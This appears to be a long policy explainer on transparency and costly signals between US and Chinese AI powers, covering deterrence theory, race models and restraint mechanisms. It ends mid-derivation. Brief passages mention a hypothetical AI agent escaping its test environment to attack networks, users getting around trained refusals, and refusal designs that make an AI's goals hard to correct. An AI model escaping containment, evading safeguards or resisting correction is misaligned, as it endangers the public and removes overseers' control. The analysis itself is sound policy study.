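# Transparency between rival AI powers: how states could show that they do not seek a decisive advantage

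## What is a transparency measure between rival AI powers, and what is it for?

A transparency measure is a step by which a state reveals to a rival something it could have kept secret. In artificial intelligence (AI), that might be the number of advanced chips in its data centres, the results of a safety test, or the news that one of its systems has gone out of control. The states that matter most are the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Each government has reason to worry that the other will gain a lead large enough to dominate it. Transparency might relieve the part of that worry that comes from not knowing what the other side has or what it intends to do with it.

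Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures and have used them since the Cold War. *AI and International Stability* (Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, 2021), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines them as actions that states take "to build trust and prevent inadvertent military conflict", generally through transparency, notification and monitoring. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists older examples: direct lines between capitals for use in nuclear crises, foreign observers at military exercises, agreed rules for rival navies at sea, and exchanges of data on troop movements. These steps change how much the other side knows, but none of them takes a weapon out of service by itself.

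### Disclosure, notification, verification and limits

Writers on AI and security often conflate four activities that require very different things of a state. Disclosure means that a state or company says what it has or does. When a government discloses something about itself, such as how many AI chips it owns, this is usually called declaration. In AI, one example of disclosure is the system card, in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks. A rival may learn a good deal from a system card, but it has to rely on the developer's word that the card is accurate.

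Notification means telling a rival about an event, and its value depends on its timing. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developers' test environment and begins to break into foreign networks. Quickly telling the rival government over a hotline that nobody ordered this may keep it from mistaking an accident for an attack.

In verification, one party checks a statement or promise made by another party it does not trust. For example, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Miles Brundage proposes accounting for compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI. Inspectors would establish how a country had used most of its advanced chips, until the unexplained remainder, or "dark compute", was small enough to tolerate. The method relies on each chip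 having a maximum number of operations per second, which lets inspectors calculate the most computing that a known stock of chips could do.

An arms limit restricts what a state may build or use, for example by capping the compute that either side may put into training a single model. A state can disclose a great deal without accepting any limit, and if nobody verifies a limit, other states have only a promise that it will be kept. Shoker and colleagues observe that governments dislike agreements that expose their capabilities, and are even less willing to cap those capabilities without a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe a further obstacle in AI, which they call a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military systems are so alike that inspectors able to tell them apart would also see military and industrial secrets. These difficulties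 help explain why most proposals for AI begin with measures softer than limits.

### What each side fears

A state arming for defence looks to its rivals much like one arming for attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis called the result the security dilemma. Steps that make one state safer make its rival less safe, the rival responds in kind, and both end up more heavily armed and more afraid. Sarah Kreps, who applies Jervis's argument to AI, attributes the problem to ambiguity. States that cannot tell a defensive measure from an offensive one assume the worst, and a state that expects to become weaker may see reason to attack before that happens.

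AI makes the ambiguity worse because so little of it is visible from outside. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but progress in AI sits in code, data and private computing clusters. The Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* recalls how the United States detected a secret Soviet atomic test in Kazakhstan. Weather aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive samples, and even then some senior officials refused to believe that the American monopoly was over. A rival's breakthrough in AI is unlikely to leave a similar physical trace.

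The worst fear in this spiral is that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the phrase to mean one state's ability to secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. This requires much more than being ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries but nuclear deterrence still holds, from a "strategic monopoly", in which the adversaries' nuclear weapons no longer protect them.

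The argument that AI could bring about such a monopoly starts from the possibility that AI systems will be able to do AI research. Each system would then help to build the next, and a small lead would grow into a large one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive during such rapid progress, since months might separate systems at roughly human level from systems far above it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts this mechanism but notes that nobody knows whether each jump in capability would be smaller than the last. If it were, the leader might never pull away.

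A large lead would then have to defeat nuclear deterrence. Cyber attacks might disable the systems a government would use to retaliate. AI might also find the mobile launchers that a state keeps moving so that they survive a first strike, and an effective missile shield could stop any remaining missiles. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could let a nuclear power disarm a rival without provoking devastating retaliation, which none has been able to do for decades. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) says that any decisive military advantage has to overcome nuclear deterrence. It adds that the leading state would not necessarily gain such an advantage if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did.

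How good would a first strike have to be? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper in game theory, reduces the attacker's problem to one line. Let V be the value of victory, D the damage from nuclear retaliation, I the outlay on the attempt and π the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal. The attacker breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, which gives a threshold of

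$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that D is 100 and I is 1. With an even chance of success, victory must be worth more than 102 to justify an attack, which is more than the harm from retaliation. The threshold rises to 1,920 if the chance of success is one in twenty, and falls to about 6 if it is 95 per cent. Even then, the attacker runs a one-in-twenty risk of failing and losing its cities.

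The doubters argue that no leader could honestly put π near one. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that an attacker would have to destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores all at once, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse against the real target. Meanwhile, the defender can add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or hide weapons on the seabed. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a bomb can also be smuggled in. Fearon's usual example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but whose arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Two sceptics interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez see cyber attack as the most plausible route, since a bunker 700 metres underground may be safe from missiles, but the networks that connect leaders to their weapons are still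 vulnerable. They too think near-certainty would be extremely hard to reach.

Fearon has the stronger argument where a state has well-hidden forces, because the opposing argument relies on capabilities that nobody has yet built. He does concede that AI might help a state seize territory that its nuclear-armed rival does not regard as vital, and that better odds for a first strike could make an intense crisis more dangerous.

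### Why the fear matters even if the advantage is impossible

None of this settles how governments will behave. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also considers the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. There it assumes that whoever comes second faces total domination and cannot strike back. Waiting therefore brings no safety, and racing looks rational even to a player who knows that the race may end in catastrophe for everyone. Fearon rejects the premise, but a leader who believes it will act on it even if it is false. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, mainly argues that what decision-makers believe about the rate of progress towards AGI matters more for stability than the actual rate.

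One resulting danger is reckless racing, and Brundage finds some evidence of it in AI companies. In about 2023 they sometimes held back a finished model for many months, while by 2025 their system cards described outside testing that lasted days or weeks. He grants that safety teams had also become more practised, but doubts that this explains all of the change. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy under which it might relax its safeguards if others did. CNAS had feared that rival armed forces would likewise cut short their tests, each believing that the other would deploy first.

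The other danger is preventive action, meaning sabotage or attack to stop a rival before it becomes too strong. This could range from cyber attack and assassination to missile strikes on data centres. Patell and Guest note that scholars differ widely on how likely this is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who think it most likely. Mueller suggests that Beijing might hold back because it is content to let American companies go first and then put the technology to better use itself, or because it doubts that Washington could control what those companies had built. Patell and Guest cite evidence against the second reason. After Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

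### How far apart the two countries are

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The newest figure, from late November 2026, is close to that average. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Epoch put GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It adds that the gap may grow to nine months, as Washington makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia and American companies guard against distillation, or training one model on another's output.

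Until the summer the movement was the other way. The UK AI Security Institute, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, estimated in July that the leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier, against six to ten months for most of 2025. (Model weights are the numbers learned in training; whoever holds them can run the model, and an open-weight developer lets anyone download them.)

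By other measures the gap looks almost trivial. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that the best American model led by 2.7 per cent in March, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state press, put the difference at around 3 per cent in October. Yet on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which had just changed its method, the best Chinese model in November scored 47 and the best American one 65. The lag in months is a better guide to dominance than any of these percentages, because it indicates how long a leader could exploit its position before the follower had something similar. Six or seven months is unlikely to be enough for a decisive advantage unless progress speeds up a great deal. *Against racing to AGI* argues that an AI that would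 overwhelm a rival equipped with today's systems might not overwhelm one that is only slightly behind.

A narrow gap nevertheless makes both sides nervous. The leader may fear losing its place, while the follower may fear that the lead is about to compound. Rankings change within weeks. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. It also quotes the scholar Samm Sacks, who calls the gap "narrow and fragile". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as they lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian concludes that perceived threats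 matter more than benchmarks. The benchmarks also cover only models that companies have released or opened to testers, so neither government can use them to tell what the other country's laboratories are holding back.

### From accidents to intentions

The first proposals to apply confidence-building to AI addressed a different worry. Imbrie and Kania, writing in 2019 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, looked for measures among the United States, China and Russia that would correct misperceptions, make policies and capabilities more visible, and guard against inadvertent escalation. They saw a drawback, which is that a state that helps its rival make AI reliable may also help it field AI weapons sooner. In the CNAS paper two years later, Horowitz and Scharre were concerned about combat that moves faster than commanders can follow, and about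 autonomous craft that turn a minor incident in contested waters into a crisis.

In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Shoker and colleagues published the resulting list of measures. The list includes crisis hotlines, incident sharing, system cards, watermarks and other ways to trace the origin of content, joint red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), table-top exercises, and the sharing of datasets and evaluations. Companies could carry out many of these themselves. Shoker and colleagues saw it as an advantage that such measures are not binding and can grow more specific as the technology develops.

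Nearly everything on that list is suited to preventing a war that neither side wants. The workshop was concerned with systems that malfunction, operators who misuse them at a tense moment, and algorithms whose unpredictable behaviour makes it harder for governments to interpret each other's signals. Better information can solve much of this. Preventive action is harder to address, since a government may understand its rival's AI accurately and attack because of what it knows.

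Patell and Guest separate three things an adversary might be unsure about: whether AI can yield a decisive advantage at all, whether the United States is on course to obtain one, and whether it would then use that advantage to threaten the adversary's survival. A declaration of chips or a shared evaluation helps show how far the United States has got, but it gives little evidence of how Washington would use an advantage, since an aggressive government and a restrained one might own the same chips. Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a state's decision not to threaten its rivals' survival even if its AI would let it do so. To reassure a rival, the state has to turn that decision into a credible commitment, a promise that the rival has reason to believe. Theorists look for that reason in costly signals, which are acts with drawbacks that would deter a state with other intentions. An adversary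 that is unsure on all three counts may need only enough added confidence to decide against preventive war, and may need it only until it expects to catch up.

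## Why is a promise not to seek dominance hard to believe?

Suppose a government expects to build powerful AI before anyone else and intends to leave its rivals alone. The rivals cannot see its intentions, so they may take it for an aggressor. Political scientists call this an information problem. But even if the rivals could read its leaders' minds, they would not know what the state would do once nobody could stop it. This is a commitment problem, and it is harder to solve because no disclosure today can settle how a state will behave under conditions that nobody has yet experienced.

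### Why rational states fight

The distinction comes from the study of war. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so there ought to be some settlement that both sides would prefer. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders might not find it.

One reason is that leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their opponents do not, and have reason to lie about them. In 1904 the Japanese chief of staff gave his country an even chance of beating Russia if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own. If the Russians had known this too, they might have conceded more over Korea and Manchuria. But they had no reason to believe Japan if it simply announced its strength, and if Japan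 had explained how its attack would succeed, it might have ruined the attack's chances. A state whose lead in AI depends on secret algorithms is in a similar position, because the evidence that would convince a rival might also help the rival catch up.

The other answer is that states may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, even when they understand each other perfectly. Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to an open gunfight. With no sheriff to protect them, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Expecting to meet again does not help, because whoever is killed cannot retaliate later.

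Something similar can happen between states when striking first brings a large advantage. Let p<sub>f</sub> be a state's chance of winning if it attacks first, p<sub>s</sub> its chance if it waits for the other to attack, and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> the two sides' costs of fighting. No peaceful settlement can sustain itself if

$$p_f - p_s > c_A + c_B$$

Fearon doubts that this alone often causes wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, they did not reason this way. He thinks preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to become weaker, has been the more important danger.

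Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains how it comes about. Two states repeatedly divide something of value, and both know that one of them will soon be stronger. To avoid an attack now, the rising state has to offer its rival at least as much as the rival could win by fighting. It can give a good deal away today, but it cannot bind itself to go on giving once it is strong enough to refuse. Let Δ be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war, and d the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one attacks when

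$$\Delta(1-d) > d$$

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, for instance, an expected shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause it. If preventive action would destroy only a twentieth, as successful sabotage might, the threshold falls to about five points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, because Δ cannot exceed one. By this reasoning, a full nuclear war would never be worth fighting to prevent a rival's rise, though less destructive forms of attack might be. But leaders may not reason this way. Patell and Guest suggest that a government that saw a threat to its existence could accept some risk of nuclear escalation.

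This model has no hidden information, so more openness would not stop the war. Openness may even bring war closer. Powell's example is Britain before the Second World War. Through the 1930s, Britain and France made ever larger concessions to Hitler because they did not know how much would satisfy him. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, the British became increasingly confident that he wanted more than they were willing to give, and they fought partly because they had learned this. A rival that looked closely at American AI might likewise learn that its fears were justified. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations to superintelligence and considers the commitment problem the greater source of danger.

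### Four ways to make a promise expensive

An aggressive state can promise good behaviour as easily as a peaceful one, which is why theorists look to costly signals. After 1945 the United States needed such signals mainly to make its threats credible, since it had to convince the world that it would fight for distant interests. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, recalls that the economist Thomas Schelling's solution was for a state to make its commitments more credible by tying its own hands. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished this from sinking costs, where a state spends money or effort in advance. According to Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, the distinction cleared up a common confusion between commitment, which tying hands provides, and signalling, which sinking costs provides.

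Quek (2020) noticed in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that Fearon's two signals differ both in when the state bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on what it does later. Combining these two distinctions gives four possible kinds of signal.

| Signal | When the state pays | Does later conduct matter? | Possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Scrapping a stock of advanced chips |
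| Instalment cost | Later | No | Paying for a permanent team of foreign observers |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks its word | Pledging in public to respect other states' sovereignty when using AI |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes: it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Placing chips with a third party that may seize them |

The chip-scrapping and observer examples are only illustrations, while the other two follow Patell and Guest. In practice, one act often combines several kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. Quek estimates the upkeep of a NATO nuclear base at about $260 million a year. A standard example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter, which is expensive to build but makes a later war less damaging. Building one therefore makes a threat to fight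 more believable. In Patell and Guest's version, the state instead gets its money back by keeping the peace.

In December 2017 Quek tested whether people find such signals convincing by giving 1,707 American adults a scenario in which one country threatened war over territory. Each read about one of the four signals, at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and judged whether the country would carry out its threat. At the highest cost, all four kinds of signal made the threat more credible. At a cost of 2, only the reducible cost did. This is mildly encouraging for arrangements such as escrow, but the experiment was very different from the problem of AI. The respondents were judging threats between imaginary countries, and none of them had to decide whether to trust another state with their own survival. Quek does cite a study in which members of an elite responded to costly signals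 much as the general public did.

### An aggressive state will pay more

A promise not to seek dominance is hard to believe because a state that secretly hopes to dominate gains more from calming its rival than a peaceful state does. The calm gives it time to reach dominance. Threats are different, because a state that is bluffing about its willingness to fight usually gains less from making a sacrifice to show resolve than a state that means it.

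Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. Say that calm in the rival is worth 10 to any state, because it removes the danger of sabotage or attack. A restrained state wants nothing more than that. To an aggressive state dominance is worth a further 100, and it has a 50 per cent chance of getting there if its rival leaves it alone. The most that each would pay for a signal that calmed the rival is then

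$$\text{restrained: } 10 \qquad\qquad \text{aggressive: } 10 + 0.5 \times 100 = 60$$

There is no up-front cost at which only the restrained state would send the signal. If the signal costs 8, both the restrained and the aggressive state will send it, and the rival learns nothing. At 30, only the aggressive state thinks it worth the money, so a rival that took the expense as proof of good intentions would mistake an aggressive state for a restrained one. At 70, neither state sends it. Lowering the odds of dominance does not help much, because the aggressive state would still pay up to 11 with a one per cent chance.

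Patell and Guest prove the general point for sunk costs in an appendix that adapts Fearon's models. Any sunk cost large enough to put off an aggressive state would also put off a restrained one. Instalments fail for the same reason, since a state that expects to dominate can accept them as part of what dominance requires. The result depends on both types of state valuing calm about equally. In the example, an up-front cost could work if a restrained state valued calm at more than 60, perhaps because it had far more to lose from a war.

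A penalty on the act of domination itself can work. In the example, it has to exceed the 100 that the aggressive state gains by dominating. If the penalty were 80, the state would accept the arrangement, wait until it was dominant, and still come out 20 ahead after the penalty. If it were 120, the state would do better to leave its rival alone. The penalty must also still hurt the state once it has become dominant, and most proposals have trouble meeting this condition.

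Such a penalty usually makes the two kinds of state behave alike. Both would accept it and enjoy the calm, and neither would go on to dominate. The rival would still not know what the other government wanted, but it would no longer need to. Patell and Guest find one case in which the two kinds behave differently. An aggressive state may be so afraid of leaving its advantage unused, and letting others catch up, that it would rather have the conflict now. If the penalty also exceeds the value of dominance plus the cost of that conflict, the aggressive state will refuse to sign, which reveals that it is aggressive.

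### What happens when power and intentions change

A penalty for breaking a promise that looks large today may be trivial to a state with overwhelming AI. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If AI produces enormous economic growth, a fine that would now cripple a government might amount to a few days' income. The loss of foreign goodwill matters less to a state that no longer needs allies or trade. States usually punish broken promises in later dealings, but by then the victim may be too weak to retaliate.

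In theory, a public promise binds a leader through audience costs, the penalties that voters or other governments impose on a leader who breaks his word. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if they thought they had gained by it. The evidence on audience costs is mixed. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen crises between great powers, which found little sign that audience costs had been crucial in any of them. Patell and Guest think that a bad reputation would do some harm even to a totally dominant state, because the state might live in a more pleasant world if it used its AI only to outgrow and out-innovate its rivals than if it had to rule them as a tyrant. But they doubt that this would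 be enough by itself.

Even a penalty that kept its value could fail, because elections and appointments can replace the people it restrains, and those who stay may come to want different things. This is the type shift problem. In signalling theory a state has a "type", which here means how much it would want to exploit a decisive advantage, and the usual models assume that the type stays fixed. In the example, a penalty of 120 restrains a government that values dominance at 100, but a successor that valued it at 200 would still gain 80 after the penalty. A rival may also expect a government to become more willing to exploit an advantage, on the principle that power corrupts.

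How much of this risk would a rival tolerate? In Patell and Guest's model it compares the expected harm of waiting with the cost of acting now. If p is the probability that a restrained state turns aggressive, V<sub>B</sub> the harm that domination would do to the rival, and c the rival's cost of preventive conflict, the rival holds back as long as

$$p \le \frac{c}{V_B}$$

If a rival would lose 100 from being dominated and 20 from a preventive conflict, to use invented numbers again, it will accept up to a 20 per cent chance that the other state later changes its mind and seeks dominance. The more the rival would lose in the conflict, the more doubt it will accept. A promise therefore needs less credibility when preventive action would mean a major war than when a deniable cyber attack would be enough.

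### Removing the option altogether

Since penalties may stop working, Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", in which a state makes itself unable to dominate others. A state could guarantee that its AI systems lack the capabilities to do so, such as designing revolutionary weapons or carrying out devastating cyber attacks. Or it could let the systems have those capabilities but ensure that they would refuse to use them, even if their own government ordered it.

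A rival that was sure such a guarantee was in place would no longer be afraid, whatever it thought of the people in charge. But nobody knows how to provide one. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Users have repeatedly found ways around trained refusals, and anyone who holds the model weights can cheaply undo the training. Leaving out dangerous capabilities is no easier, because they may be a by-product of making a system more capable in general.

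The rival would then need to confirm that every system it knew about complied with the guarantee, that nobody had altered those systems since, and that no others existed in secret. This would require intrusive hardware inspections, and the inspected state would want to hide much of what the inspectors needed to see.

A guarantee about AI systems would also not cover what they invent. Suppose that a model refuses to plan attacks but helps to discover a new material or sensor that makes submarines easy to find. The navy could use the discovery without asking the model for more help. To close this gap, the state would have to stop its AI from helping with much ordinary science. And since AI systems increasingly help to build the next generation, each would have to refuse to help with a successor that lacked the guarantee. That would make the principle of sovereignty very hard to remove, but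 it would also make a mistake or a malicious instruction very hard to remove. Many researchers regard the ability to correct an AI system's goals as a basic safeguard against accidents, and this mechanism would deliberately weaken it.

### What Washington could do now

For the near term, Patell and Guest propose a package of weaker measures for the United States, in the hope that together they will achieve what none could alone. They start with diplomacy. A government can give private assurances whether or not it means them, but officials who say the same things over many years provide some evidence of what their government wants. Regular meetings also help with the type shift problem, since a rival can keep checking whether American aims have changed. They also let Washington find out whether anyone believes its assurances before it is too late to do more.

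Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that Washington should reassure Beijing that it does not mean to undermine the Chinese leadership's authority. They warn that if the Communist Party came to see American AI as a threat to its rule, for example as a means of stirring up dissent within China, it might cut corners on safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan or attack weak points in the chip supply chain. A promise never to launch a disarming strike would not address this fear. Beijing would also want to know that the United States would not use AI to bring down its government from within, which is harder to define and much harder to detect than a strike.

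Patell and Guest also propose writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. The United States has already accepted the principle in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. This would be a weak guarantee, for the reasons already given, but it becomes a more useful signal if the government also has to follow a public process to change the specification, audits any removal of the safeguard and lets few people use the altered models. An official who wanted to misuse the system would then have to break several rules, which gives others more chances to object. Spending heavily on research to make models follow their specifications would be less persuasive, because a government with aggressive aims would want obedient AI too.

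Another option is to build chips that will not run systems with certain dangerous capabilities. The technology may need several more years of development, and it would not solve the problem of inventions that are both useful and dangerous.

The most concrete proposals concern American institutions. A president could appoint people with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, but a rival might not know that record or might expect high office to change them. The Pentagon keeps its most sensitive weapons in Special Access Programs, and the defence secretary can restrict knowledge of some of these programs to a handful of people in Congress. Patell and Guest suggest removing that power for weapons derived from AI. They also want the Pentagon to affirm that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression, though they see a risk that announcing rules for a new class of weapon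 might lead a rival to think the weapon was coming.

Congress could also take back some control over the use of force. American presidents ordered air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 on the view that they did not need its approval. A law requiring consultation would give opponents of an attack a chance to speak, and would make it politically harder for a president to ignore them. The wording matters a great deal, because an attack by AI-enabled weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in an afternoon. A 2014 bill might not have covered such an attack, since it defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week.

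Covert action may matter even more, given what Brundage and Werner say about Beijing's fears. American law defines it as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The president normally has to notify the intelligence committees of Congress before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances he can tell only eight senior members, or can inform the committees afterwards "in a timely fashion". Congress and the White House have disputed what that phrase means. Patell and Guest propose replacing the phrase with a fixed deadline, and removing a provision that lets the president keep withholding information from the wider committees after 180 days.

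A Chinese planner would have reason to discount much of this. A later president could withdraw a policy against first strikes, and a later Congress could repeal a law. The wars of recent decades suggest that presidents find ways round such restrictions. The measures can still slow a decision and involve more people in it, which gives a rival more time and more chances to notice. They also depend on a legislature that can resist the executive. Patell and Guest write only about the United States and leave open how other countries could adapt their ideas. China's leaders could not easily offer an equivalent of congressional oversight, although Quek points to research suggesting that authoritarian leaders face audience costs too.

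### Escrow, shields and automatic punishment

Patell and Guest think governments might consider more drastic mechanisms if the risk of preventive war became severe. They describe these mechanisms as speculative and say the United States is very unlikely to accept them today.

A state can make its promise more believable by placing valuable assets in escrow with a third party and losing them if it breaks the promise. The cost is therefore reducible, and the parties can in principle make it as large as they like. Deciding when to return the assets is difficult, because a state that knew the date could wait for it and attack the next day. Patell and Guest propose using AI chips, which would never need to be returned. The United States could house a large number of them in a country it does not control and keep using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States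 broke its promise.

It is still unclear how many chips would be enough. In the earlier example, the loss would have to outweigh dominance worth 100, and a state with powerful AI might be able to replace the chips quickly. Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit as the American economy grows, or pledging things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as treasured historical artefacts. But the threat of losing artefacts seems unlikely to deter a government from seeking world domination. A dominant state might also recover its assets by force, although it would have to attack the host and its main target at the same moment, before the host could destroy the assets.

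Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Eric Drexler proposed them in the 1980s, in a book about nanotechnology. The electronic locks that prevent anyone from launching a nuclear weapon without authorisation are a partial precedent, but they restrain individuals, not the state. For active shields to reassure a rival, they would have to make up much of the arsenal, and the rival would have to be sure that nobody had removed the restriction or was building unrestricted weapons elsewhere. Their owner could try to trigger them by faking an attack, and an enemy could try to conceal a real one, which would leave the owner defenceless. A simpler restriction would be easier to trust. For example, a missile that disabled itself on entering a particular country's airspace would only need to detect its location, not determine who had started a war.

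With automatic degradation, a first strike would trigger a mechanism that destroys or locks the attacker's own assets, for example by cutting power to its military data centres. Similarly, under the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, sanctions returned automatically if a participant notified the United Nations Security Council of a serious violation, unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. If the parties can stop the punishment, a dominant state may bully them into doing so. But without a way to stop it, a false alarm could cripple a country that has done nothing wrong, and an enemy would have a strong reason to fake one.

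These mechanisms come closer to the penalty the theory requires, because they do not rely on voters or foreign governments to impose it. But they become plausible only once others have solved the problems of verification and deception. Their demands on a state are also greatest just as it is about to become strong enough to refuse them.

### Is partial reassurance enough?

Patell and Guest accept that their measures will probably not completely reassure an adversary that is sure the United States wants to use a decisive advantage and will obtain one. But they argue that adversaries are unlikely to be so sure, and that reassurance only has to bring the risk an adversary sees below the point at which it would attack.

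To continue with invented numbers, suppose that an adversary puts the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 50 per cent. If it is possible, the adversary thinks it 60 per cent likely that the United States will obtain it, and then 80 per cent likely that Washington will use it to threaten the adversary's survival. The overall risk is

$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.24$$

As before, suppose the adversary counts domination as a loss of 100 and preventive conflict as a loss of 20, so it attacks if it puts the risk of domination above 0.20. If American restraint measures lower its estimate of the chance of aggression from 80 to 60 per cent, the risk falls from 0.24 to 0.18 and it holds back, although it still thinks aggression more likely than not. If it put the other two probabilities at 100 per cent, Washington would have to lower that estimate from 80 to 20 per cent to prevent an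 attack.

The best argument for this approach is that its measures can be sufficient while both states doubt that a decisive advantage is possible. As AI improves, however, an adversary may become more confident that such an advantage is possible and that the United States is about to have one. The same measures would then be likely to fail. The doubt might last long enough, especially if the adversary expected to catch up, but nobody can count on that.

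Some Americans would object to reassuring an adversary at all, because they think it gives something up for nothing. Patell and Guest answer that the United States would do it for its own benefit. Even a war it won would probably do it severe harm, and it could lower the risk of war by giving up only the ability to threaten other countries' survival. They note that the United States at times designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than for victory over the Soviet Union. Their argument is convincing for measures such as oversight of covert action, which many Americans might want anyway. It is less convincing for escrow or automatic punishment, which would leave important American assets vulnerable to a foreign host or a faulty sensor. Patell and Guest acknowledge that it is far from obvious that the United States should surrender so much of its sovereignty. They also worry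 that once a state shows it can bind itself, its adversaries may press it for further commitments unrelated to their survival.

Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja raised a more basic objection in 2025, writing that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. They prefer deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival that gets too close to building ASI. They may well be right about a state that already has overwhelming power, since no one has proposed a penalty that would clearly still work against it. But a government can be deeply suspicious of its rival and still decide not to attack, if it thinks waiting is less dangerous. Deterrence also requires trust. Schelling argued that a threat works only if the other side also believes that it will be safe if it complies. A state that stopped its most advanced AI project under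 threat of sabotage would have to believe that its rivals would not use the pause to overtake it.

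## Does knowing a rival's progress slow a race or speed it up?

No disclosure today can settle how a state will behave once it is dominant, but rivals could learn a good deal from disclosure about how close the state is to dominance. That knowledge might calm rivals who have been imagining something worse. Game theorists who study technology races have found that it can also make them more reckless, because two competitors who learn that they are nearly level have the most to gain from cutting corners.

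### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early model that later ones extend. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and an upper limit μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

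A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who builds the AI, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the gap between them is L. If the leader picks safety s, the laggard can let it win, which is worth (1 − e)s to the laggard. Or it can overtake. To make up the gap it has to take fewer precautions than the leader, so its own safety must be just below s − L, and that is also what overtaking is worth to it. The laggard therefore stays behind as long as

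$$(1-e)s \ge s - L, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s \le \frac{L}{e}$$

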